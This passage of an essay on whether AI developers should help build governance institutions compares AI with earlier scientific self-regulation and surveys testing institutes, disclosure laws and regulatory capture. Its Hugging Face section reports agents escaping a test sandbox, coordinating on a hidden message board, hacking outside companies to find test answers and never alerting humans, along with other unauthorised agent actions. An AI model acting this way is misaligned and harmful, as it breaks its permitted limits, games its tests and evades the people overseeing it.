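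Privately funded buyers are exempt, as they were from the NIH guidelines fifty years earlier. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese article on the policy, reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT sees another gap. Someone could order many fragments shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them together. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole American market.

Other governments have made no more progress. Britain has had voluntary guidance since 2024, and in August 2026 its ministers were considering a law, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The European Union has proposed compulsory screening with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, but Mehta and Hopkins do not expect adoption before 2027. A similar bill in New Zealand has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetically modified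 organisms.

### Which conditions hold in AI

In each case something besides conscience made it easier to act.

| | Atomic scientists | Asilomar | Gene synthesis companies | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to cooperate | Up to 3,000 volunteers, though the campaign could succeed without most of them | About 150 leading researchers and their laboratories | Five companies at first | A few companies with thousands of staff, in at least two rival countries |
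| Who paid for the technology | The US government | Mostly public funders | Customers, many with federal grants | Investors and customers |
| What outside rule they feared | A bill already before Congress | Possible legislation | Badly drafted criminal law | State laws, and federal ones still under debate |
| What acting cost them | Research time | A delay to some experiments | Staff time and a few sales | Little for helping to write rules, but perhaps a commercial lead for slowing down |

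The condition that AI meets best is having few participants, since few companies can train the most capable models and six of them already belong to the Frontier Model Forum. But while the researchers at Asilomar could each decide what to do in their own laboratory, an engineer at an AI company needs her employer's permission. OpenAI's firing of three researchers in October shows how uncertain the limits of that permission can be.

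AI developers largely lack a shared funder that could set rules for them. NIH turned the Asilomar principles into conditions on its grants without waiting for Congress, and the White House has now done much the same with DNA synthesis screening. Such conditions are quick to impose but bind only those who take the money. They could reach university AI researchers and companies that want government contracts, but private investors pay for most frontier training, so binding every company that trains a frontier model would take a statute.

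Scientists' desire for credit also helped to sustain the 1974 moratorium. Fredrickson describes publication and priority of discovery as a scientist's main reward. Anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to admit it to claim a discovery, so they had little to gain by cheating. An AI company can train a model in secret, use it for its own research, and profit without publishing anything. A pause in AI would therefore need inspectors, which the 1974 moratorium did not.

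Fear of outside regulation led the atomic scientists to fight one bill and support another, and it led five gene synthesis companies to write a standard in 2009 before someone else wrote one for them. Grace also examines the risk of legislation in her study of the 1975 Asilomar conference. In AI, the same fear has had mixed effects. Some companies have published safety frameworks that legislators later copied into law, but fear of regulation has also motivated spending on election campaigns against the people writing those laws. Neither the biologists at Asilomar nor the gene synthesis companies had the money to campaign on that scale.

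AI developers have no counterpart to the atomic scientists' war service. The atomic scientists had worked for their government, and everybody had seen what they built. TIME wrote that they behaved as if they were "the world's guilty men". A senator could not easily dismiss their warnings as speculation or marketing. Politicians still tend to treat claims about AI that way, according to one Anthropic employee who signed the pacing letter.

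The gene synthesis companies are the closest match to AI companies, because they are also private competitors whose safety work costs them money and mostly benefits other people. They maintained a useful standard for seventeen years but could not make a rival in another country adopt it. They may also have had an advantage over AI companies, because a supplier can refuse a dangerous order and still sell everything else, whereas an AI company that finds its best new model dangerous may have to hold back the product its investors are paying for.

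## How developers' involvement affects governments' capacity to govern AI

NIH could turn the Asilomar scientists' advice into rules because it had staff, money and authority over grants. Governments dealing with AI often lack at least one of these. Blaming this on developers who leave the work to others assumes that a developer who feels responsible for institutions is more likely to join a public body, testify, disclose what she knows, give officials access to a model or help draft a standard. It also assumes that her participation adds to governance capacity.

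The studies of developers' attitudes by Nathan and Hyams, O'Donovan and colleagues, the Pew Research Center, and Román Almánzar and colleagues recorded opinions or intentions. They did not measure effects on governments, follow anyone into public service, or compare governments that had more help from developers with those that had less. Evidence of such effects has to come from what particular people and institutions have done, but the outcomes in those cases usually have several causes.

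### From feeling responsible to taking part

Some developers accept much lower pay to work for a government. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, had roughly 100 employees in May 2026. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), staff below senior level earn at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000). Many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty". Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded AISI, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining AISI to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and heading for $900 billion when he was interviewed. Hogarth said he believed "the government has a role to play".

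Few people would give up that much for an opinion they didn't hold. But AISI's recruits may also have wanted to examine every leading company's models, which they couldn't do at any single company, or expected time in government to help their careers. Nobody has counted the developers who held the same opinion just as strongly and stayed in their jobs.

US government pay is almost the same. IFP bases its cost estimates for AISI's US counterpart on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and warns that senior researchers would need more. An engineer whose total pay is $2 million a year would give up about 90% of it to work for either government. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees described a "brain drain" from Washington even before ChatGPT was released.

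But governments don't need many such people. If a tenth of those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day took government jobs, they would roughly equal AISI's entire staff in number.

Governments can also reject developers who are willing to work for them. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. That Burns took the job suggests he had both the sense of responsibility and the expertise to help the government govern AI, but he could not control whether he stayed in the job. His removal might reasonably discourage other developers at Anthropic from applying.

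People also move from government to AI companies. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The official committee that reviews such appointments noted in the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that he had been responsible for numerous decisions affecting the AI sector. A former minister can help a company understand government. But the hope of such a job can lead to capture, as in Thompson's example of the oil regulators.

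### Staff, money and legal power

Three public bodies do most of the examining of frontier models in Britain, the United States and the European Union. The American one, CAISI, is part of NIST. By November 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports, but the older name is still more familiar. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

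| | Staff | Money | Can it compel a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Roughly 100 in May 2026 | £360 million of government backing by May 2026, and another £120 million announced in October | No |
| CAISI (US) | Less than a third of AISI's in mid-2026 | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over 2025 and 2026 | No |
| AI Office (EU) | About 40 in its AI safety unit in September 2026; 38 extra staff for the office announced in July | Part of the Commission's budget | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |

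Accounts of CAISI's budget differ because some include the loan. ABC News leaves it out and puts the budget at about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer includes half of it, which brings the year's budget to $15 million, and says AISI has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply that AISI spends between $80 million and $90 million a year.

IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI plan. Before Anthropic announced Mythos, the White House requested $27 million for 2027. The United States would have to spend $850 million to match the UK's AISI as a share of total government spending.

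The AI Office has the strongest powers of the three. However, according to Parekh's summary of a New York Times investigation, the Commission did not appoint its 60-member scientific panel on frontier models until June 2026, nearly two years after the AI Act became law. Fortune (2026) reported the 38 new posts on 31 July, two days before the enforcement powers took effect.

### What developers' help has added

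Sunak created AISI partly because of what AI developers told him. In 2023 he met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, in Downing Street. As Sunak recalls it, they said that AI's abilities were accelerating and that the pace surprised even them. He announced the institute that November. The executives had raised the problem, but Sunak chose the remedy and found the money for it.

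Developers' help has been just as important to AISI's work. AISI has recruited senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and has "priority access to top models". One of its teams, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips, then shared the results with OpenAI so that it could fix the problem. AISI also found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled person, who would need about 20 hours. By 2026 it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT, the government department it belongs to.

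Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April, and AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement. A government without former developers on its staff could hardly have worked so quickly, and without Anthropic's cooperation it would have had nothing to test. There is therefore good reason to think that developers' participation adds to governments' capacity by giving them expertise and information.

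CAISI shows how little technical talent can achieve on its own. It is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and in mid-2026 its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. In June the administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's most capable models. CAISI seems to have tested one of them days earlier, but Transformer found that its results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

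That month the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to two White House officials about the reports. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of their recent models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately, so the count is a poor measure of its skill, though it roughly indicates its influence.

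Comparing the two institutes is the closest thing to a test of what developers' participation adds. Both recruited from frontier companies and tested those companies' models, but AISI became much more influential. It had several times as much money, and its chief technology officer also advised the prime minister. Two countries are too few to show how much each advantage contributed, but developers' willingness to participate does not explain the difference in influence.

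Even a capable institute may be of limited use to a legislature. In September the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had waited almost two months for anyone to confirm its request to meet AISI. AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so members of Parliament who want to write a law may know little more about frontier models than what newspapers report.

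### Help that companies can withdraw

AISI has no right to see developers' models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI, according to the Financial Times. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says this was the first time a company had kept a major model from AISI before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming more protectionist, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes a fear that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

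On 2 September, AISI's staff could no longer tell ministers what the newest model could do, although they were as skilled as they had been in August. Anthropic had also been the most generous company in April. Voluntary access can therefore make a government look more capable than it is, because officials get used to information they cannot demand.

Governments also depend on companies for information and access to models. AISI's researchers do not learn how companies train their top models. Weeks after the release of Mythos, the US agency that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still could not use it. IFP describes companies' briefings to policymakers as infrequent and "sanitized".

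Britain's newest institution, a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, will also depend on companies for computing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) commits £100 million to the laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory will not regulate either company, so the conflict of interest is milder than it would be if they funded AISI, which is getting its extra £120 million from taxpayers. But if the companies let the credits lapse, the government would have to pay for the computing itself or do less.

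### What companies now have to disclose

A developer's sense of responsibility matters less once a law requires her company to hand over information. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the main duties. In California and New York, the attorney general can sue companies that break the rules.

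| Law | When it applies | What large frontier developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, pay for an independent audit every year |
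| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce it since 2 August 2026 | Report serious incidents "without undue delay" and cooperate with investigations |

The EU AI Act reaches furthest. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, along with possible corrective measures. Officials can demand technical records, examine how a model works, question a company's staff and order changes, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). The Next Web reported in August that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

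Legal compulsion also makes it easier for individual developers to act on a sense of responsibility. The Commission has opened a confidential channel through which employees can report violations. An engineer who thinks her company is hiding an incident can now tell an official with the power to ask for the records, instead of having to choose between staying silent, resigning and talking to a journalist.

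Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, explain why regulators need information from developers before anything goes wrong. Financial supervisors and data protection authorities usually hold a firm to account after a failure, assuming that it understood the risk and could control it. If a bank's AI agent sends payments to the wrong people, the developer may have seen similar behaviour in testing and kept it confidential. Or the fault may have arisen only when another company combined the model with its own software, so nobody knew of it. In either case, questioning the bank afterwards would reveal little. Reed and colleagues want regulation to reach the developers and intermediaries who shape the risk. Their research, which Microsoft funded, deals mainly with rules for firms that use AI, but the same reasoning applies to a regulator of frontier companies.

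Governments that require AI developers to disclose incidents also need staff to read the disclosures. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked for, according to Parekh. If the companies reported every episode to the AI Office, each of the 40 or so people in its safety unit would have hundreds to assess.

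### What regulators knew about the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well two models could find and exploit software flaws, and had relaxed some of their safeguards. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the software that sealed off the test, reached the internet, and attacked Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the test's answers.

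OpenAI's staff had the earliest warnings. According to Casar (2026), a member of Congress, agents first got past the company's internet boundary on 26 May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that around that time an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission and an agent using an improvised message board. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue. Another alarm on 5 July did not stop it either. There is no public record that OpenAI told any government about these warnings at the time.

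Law enforcement first heard of the attack from the victim, Hugging Face, which announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, writes that many of the experts he spoke to assumed a foreign government was behind it. OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July, two days after its agents had also broken into part of its own cloud systems.

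Foo (2026) quotes a European Commission official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had hacked three other organisations, had both informed the Commission "bilaterally" before going public. The official did not say when.

American authorities mostly worked from what OpenAI had published. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, spoke to OpenAI employees after the announcement, according to Representative Lieu's office. On 4 August a group of State Attorneys General (2026) wrote that "facts already in the public record" suggested OpenAI might have broken the law, and asked it to preserve its documents. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena about three weeks later.

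Twenty-nine members of the House wrote to Altman on 10 August, in a letter published by Representative Casar's office (2026). They asked basic questions, such as when the agents reached the internet, whether OpenAI or Hugging Face detected the breach first, and which government agencies OpenAI had told. As members of the minority party, they could not compel an answer. According to Casar, OpenAI's reply of 31 August did not name any agency, although the Commission had already confirmed that it had been told.

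OpenAI did let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They established that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated through the message board, that about 700 had joined the attack, and that none had alerted a human. But OpenAI decided what they could examine. Casar writes that the investigators had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first breach in May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing The New York Times, says they were limited to data from a single week.

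None of the three state laws would have required OpenAI to report the breach, according to Bailey, and only California's, SB 53, was in force. Callahan agrees in *OpenAI’s Rogue Agent Breach Exposes a Regulatory Vacuum California Can’t Close* that SB 53 does not cover containment failures during testing. In Europe, the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model's release there, so it was unclear whether the Act covered the breach. Legislators had written the rules mainly for products, and OpenAI was still testing this model.

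A better-drafted rule could have required OpenAI to report unauthorised internet access within 72 hours of noticing it. A regulator could then have known about the problem around the start of June, some six weeks before Hugging Face's announcement. But a reporting duty still relies on developers' judgment about what they are seeing, and the staff who saw the early signs might not have recognised them as reportable. Their colleagues on call a month later did not think a similar signal was serious enough to stop the test.

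Enforcement of the European duty has begun with an incident in the spring, when OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to message one another. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes a Commission spokesperson saying that such reports are "not just a tick-box". He would not say when OpenAI filed its report, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met the requirement to report without undue delay. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month.

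AISI had a smaller incident of its own during the summer, when agents it was testing took unauthorised actions involving real outside accounts and services. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access but had not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do online. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI ended the tests, disabled access to the models and briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre later the same day. Because public employees were running the test, another public body learned of the problem within hours, without a company having to decide whether to report it.

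### Money, politics, rivalry and speed

Developers' reluctance doesn't explain CAISI's small budget well. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The $84 million that IFP recommends for CAISI is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet.

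Congress's procedures partly explain why the money has not followed. In June a House committee advanced a bill, written by Representative Jay Obernolte according to *Roll Call*, that would give CAISI a basis in law. According to Transformer, some members wanted to authorise closer to $100 million, but a rule against exceeding the appropriators' ceiling limited the figure to $20 million. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee, including overheads, the increase over this year's $15 million would pay for about fourteen people.

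Legislators have also put other matters first. According to Parekh, the bipartisan bill on safety testing that Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted in April had made no progress five months later, and neither had dozens of other proposals. Representative Ted Lieu proposed a mandatory "kill switch" after the Hugging Face breach but could not find enough support. President Trump has called AI safety risks a "hoax". In Britain, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto. Two years later Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, was still asking the government to introduce them. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reports more modest plans in October to adjust legislation and improve the response to incidents.

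Rivalry between states weakens governments' capacity to govern AI in ways that no developer can fix by joining a testing institute. The American export order in June threatened the European Commission's newly gained access to Anthropic's latest models. A critic quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) complained that the order kept allied governments from using the models for cyber defence when they most needed them. Many countries are waiting for the United States and China to act first, and Trump told the UN in September that his government would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI.

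Developers could help governments most by making it easier to keep up with the speed of the technology. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in early 2021, well before ChatGPT, with uses such as facial recognition in mind. Parliaments cannot rewrite statutes every few months, but if developers tell a testing institute what their next models will be able to do, its staff can redesign a test in weeks.

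Developers have some influence over these causes. AI companies lobby the legislators who set budgets and priorities, and a legislator's sense of urgency depends partly on what people inside the companies are willing to tell her. If somebody at OpenAI had told a congressional committee in May that agents were getting onto the internet, legislators might have taken more interest in the bills.

Better information does not reliably lead governments to act, though. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Transformer in the summer that CAISI might suddenly get more support once "some scary thing happens". The Hugging Face breach became public within weeks. In November, CAISI still had $10 million a year and no permanent director, and its staff were informally reporting to the White House.

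## Arguments over whether building institutions is the developers' job

Developers can give governments expertise and information that officials would struggle to get elsewhere, but that doesn't mean they are obliged to. Giving blood saves lives, yet few people think a healthy adult who never donates has wronged anybody. The moral dispute is over whether a developer who leaves institution-building to others is like that adult, or like someone who creates a danger and leaves others to deal with it.

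Hedlund and Persson (2025), in *Distribution of responsibility for AI development*, study forward-looking responsibility, the obligation to make sure that a particular state of affairs comes about. For example, a driver who knows there is a ladder in the road has this obligation before anyone hits it. Removing the ladder may well be someone else's job, but the driver still has to make sure that someone is coming to do it.

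### Developers create the risk

The driver's case suggests an argument with three premises:

1. People who help to create a serious risk to others ought to help reduce it.
2. Developers help to create serious risks by building advanced AI.
3. Reducing these risks takes governance institutions, because no company can control the models that other companies build.

If all three premises are true, developers ought to help build the institutions. A developer will probably object that the second premise doesn't apply to her, because she is one of thousands, her employer would replace her within weeks if she left, and nobody could trace a future disaster to her code.

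In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that excuses of this sort rely on the wrong model of responsibility. Her example was clothing made in sweatshops. One American retailer, J.C. Penney, had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, so a shopper could truthfully say that she had never mistreated a garment worker. Under what Young calls the liability model, people are responsible only for particular harms caused by their voluntary acts, so the shopper is not responsible. Under her "social connection model", everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it, whether or not they are to blame. They can meet this responsibility only by organising with others, since one shopper's boycott would not change the factories.

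Factory owners argue that competitors would undercut them if they treated workers better, much as AI companies say they can't slow down alone. Young accepts that this competitive pressure is real, but points out that it is the usual justification for labour laws, which let a decent employer stop worrying about less scrupulous ones.

The comparison is imperfect because Young was writing about structural injustice, in which social processes threaten large groups with domination or deprivation while enriching or empowering others. An AI catastrophe that killed developers along with everyone else would not fit that description well. The distribution of risk beforehand fits better, because developers and investors receive pay and profits for taking the risk, and nobody has asked the rest of the world whether it accepts it.

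In *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, Gunnemyr argues that taking part in an unjust process is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a responsibility to change it. People who could greatly reduce child prostitution seem to have some responsibility to do so even if they have no connection with the trade, but Young's social connection model denies this. Other people take part in an unjust process but may have no responsibility to change it, because they have a good excuse or a weightier obligation. Gunnemyr suspects that participation seems decisive only because most participants also meet some other condition, such as keeping the injustice going, being to blame for it, benefiting from it, having ties to its victims or being able to change it.

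A senior developer at a frontier company meets several of these conditions, so she is still responsible under Gunnemyr's correction. The correction also extends responsibility to other people, such as a retired professor who understands the models but never built one, and it weakens the argument that a junior employee who can change very little is responsible.

Young treats this kind of responsibility as partly discretionary. In Gunnemyr's example, a parent should make sure a child learns to swim but can largely decide how and when. This freedom over timing is a problem for AI, because a developer could put off building institutions every year until the technology is too entrenched to steer.

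### Developers know first

Another argument is based on what developers know. Anyone who knows, or should know, that their work endangers others must take reasonable care to prevent the harm. Developers usually learn of the dangers before anyone else. If careful engineering is not enough, reasonable care includes helping to build institutions that could prevent the harm.

The philosopher Heather Douglas defends the first of these premises in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003). She argues that scientists should be held to the same standards of recklessness and negligence as everyone else. A farmer who burns brush off a field in a dry summer is reckless if he knows the fire may spread, and negligent if he never considers the risk. Douglas rejects a tradition that exempted scientists from these standards because knowledge was so valuable. If knowledge outweighed everything else,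 she replies, we would willingly let our children be used for chemical testing.

Some roles reduce a person's general duties. A defence lawyer need not report a client's past crimes, but only because the justice system gives other people the job of uncovering them. A developer who says that building institutions is somebody else's job is in effect claiming the same exemption. By Douglas's reasoning, the developer is entitled to it only where other people exist who can do the work. The excuse would therefore be stronger in the European Union, where the AI Office has legal powers, than in the United States, where CAISI has none, and it would grow stronger everywhere as public institutions grew.

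Douglas also warns scientists that they would lose most of their independence if they handed over their responsibility entirely, because overseers would have to follow the research at every stage, with authority to change it. Outsiders might still miss things. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Hans Bethe worked out that the explosion could not set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, and Douglas doubts that anyone outside the project could have foreseen that danger and ruled it out.

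The argument is weakest where it moves from taking care in one's own work to building a regulator. Douglas counts "the burdens of governance in the scientific community" among scientists' duties, but this means governing science from within, for instance by reviewing colleagues' papers. More recently she has called for "clear and precise responsibility floors", the main one being "don't make the world worse", according to The Irish Times' *It’s cool isn’t a good reason for scientists to develop harmful technologies* (2024). A developer could meet that minimum by resigning, without helping to build a regulator.

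Under the argument from knowledge, a developer who keeps building systems that nobody can yet control has to make the risk reasonable somehow, and helping to build institutions is one of the few ways she can do that. The argument no longer applies to her if she stops building them.

### Developers have the means and the time

An argument from ability would still apply to the developer who resigned. On this view, people who can prevent serious harm without great sacrifice should do so, and many developers have the skills, savings and contacts to help. But the argument implies too many obligations. The same engineer could also teach mathematics in a poor school or give most of her salary to famine relief, and nobody can take every opportunity to help.

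Politi (2024) argues in *The Collective Responsibilities of Science* that although individual scientists may have no guidance on which of their duties to put first, a group can divide the duties among its members. A laboratory of fifty people, for example, would only have to choose two to send to a standards body and relieve them of other work. Choosing them would also remove the uncertainty that lets everyone in the volunteer's dilemma wait for someone else.

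There are political as well as technical reasons to act before any harm is visible. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes a race between policymakers, who are learning which rules AI needs, and an industry that gains political power as it grows. By the time officials know the right rule, the industry may be strong enough to block it. Callander's proposals partly avoid the danger of writing rules too early, because a legislature can give an agency authority over AI now and let it write the detailed rules later. He wonders how different finance would look if Congress had created the consumer protection bureau before the malpractice of the 2000s.

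This argument applies especially to developers. If Callander is right, a developer's own employer becomes harder to regulate while she waits for proof of harm before supporting a regulator.

### Authority, skill and power

Those who deny that developers have such a duty often appeal to democracy. They argue that binding rules are legitimate only if the people who live under them can remove whoever made them, so developers, whom nobody elected, should not make the rules. Senator Ted Kennedy said something similar about the biologists who met at Asilomar, who had set their own agenda. Stilgoe, in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation*, quotes him as calling their efforts "commendable" but "inadequate", because the issues went "far beyond their technical competence". Maria Hedlund took up the same worry about AI experts in a 2024 lecture. Chalmers announced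 it, in *AI Ethics with Maria Hedlund* (2024), with the question of what the experts' responsibility would mean for democracy.

The premises are sound, but they show only that developers must not decide what the rules are, not that building institutions is "somebody else's job". A developer who explains to a legislative committee how a model behaves is not taking over the legislature's role, just as a witness does not take over the jury's. The same principle even supports a duty to explain, since voters can hardly control a technology that their representatives don't understand.

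A second objection is that skilled engineers may lack political skill. An engineer may draft a bad bill, offend the legislators whose support she needs, and neglect safety research that only she could do. This is a good reason to keep most engineers away from drafting bills. But much of the work of governing AI is technical, and engineers may do that work very well even if they are bad at politics.

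Another objection is that people can have a duty to do only what they are able to do, and a single employee can't commit her company to anything and may lose her job for trying. Young would reply that hardly anyone can meet this kind of responsibility alone. She assigns it even to sweatshop workers, who have the strongest interest in change and useful knowledge of the factories, though they need support from better-placed people where they are not free to organise. She also holds that people with more power over a process bear more responsibility for it. The objection therefore moves much of the burden from engineers to executives without removing it from developers as a group.

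### The capture objection

The objections about authority, skill and power would at most excuse developers from helping. Regulatory capture is a reason to think that they ought *not* to help:

1. People who help to write a rule can bend it towards their own interests.
2. AI companies' interests differ from the public's, and developers depend on those companies for their pay.
3. Officials who rely on developers for their knowledge will often fail to notice the bending.

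On this argument, a conscientious developer serves the public best by keeping away.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what counts as capture. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues count only policy outcomes that harm the public interest and result from industry influence, so influence that leads to a good rule isn't capture. The definition is sensible but hard to apply, because people disagree about the public interest. In 17 interviews, AI policy experts gave Wei and colleagues 14 different goals for regulation.

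The experts named agenda-setting as a way companies exert influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, describing how companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others. They mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in ten, and the selective release of information in nine. They described little outright corruption. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue "in the technical weeds", and compared this to disputing a strategy with the military, which knows its own statistics better than any critic and can always produce more.

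A sincere developer can unknowingly support rules that favor their employer over its rivals. The R Street Institute, a think tank, applies the "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulation to AI. Baptists campaigned on moral grounds for laws that closed bars, and bootleggers profited from those laws by selling liquor illegally. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. An engineer might recommend a demanding test out of real concern, and a rich employer might welcome it because poorer rivals can't afford it.

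Most of the experts feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors, and one of them thought this hardly mattered when a single training run costs a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that large technology companies have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones to keep rivals out. It also lists other groups whose interests AI threatens, including lawyers, health care firms and media companies. If developers stayed away, a regulator could fall under the influence of one of these groups instead.

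### How much capture there has been

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. But the interviews took place in January and February 2024, before the fight over SB 1047 and before AI companies and their investors began spending heavily on elections. None of the experts worked for a company developing general-purpose AI models at the time.

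In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and the evasion or contentious interpretation of existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. The count shows how varied the tactics are, but Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Some of the instances would not count as capture under Wei and colleagues' definition, since a company that breaks a copyright law has not changed that law.

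Companies might capture regulators by overwhelming officials with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examining 2,664 substantial written comments to US agencies on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that companies capture regulators through information.

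That result is only mildly reassuring. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, and a company that describes its own unpublished tests may have nothing to cite. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. If businesses have more influence while citing less evidence, their influence must come from something other than the evidence they cite.

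### Rules written without developers

Defenders of industry participation reply that regulators who lack developers' knowledge write unworkable rules. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, says that many state laws and bills may have been written without consulting AI companies of all sizes. His example is proposals in Utah and Washington to make AI companions remind users, in some cases every hour, that they are talking to a machine. People may learn to ignore the reminders, along with more important warnings. Frazier wants policymakers to listen to executives such as Dario Amodei but to keep a "healthy skepticism", given how much money Amodei has at stake.

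The reply is right in general, but the example gives it little support. To find out whether people ignore repeated warnings, a legislature could have asked a psychologist who had never worked for an AI company. Developers are harder to replace on questions about how an unreleased model behaves, or how a model might pass a test it should fail.

Even then, officials can't count on companies to tell them the truth. Callander cites his work with Li on companies that know more than policymakers about the harm their products could do. Policymakers struggle to get this information from firms that hope to profit, and more competition makes it harder.

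*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to dominant technology companies, which have the expertise but also a stake in the rules. The lack of expertise in government thus leads to both capture and unworkable rules. A government with its own experts could listen to developers and notice when they were wrong. Wei and colleagues accordingly recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, with funding from outside industry.

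Some critics are less concerned with expertise than with capitalist interests. Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Policy for Whom?* that AI governance must confront those interests, not accommodate them. They would presumably see little point in safeguards that make a company's participation more respectable. But their argument is about companies and owners, so it does not rule out a role for a developer who quits and takes her knowledge to a public body.

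### Contributing without deciding

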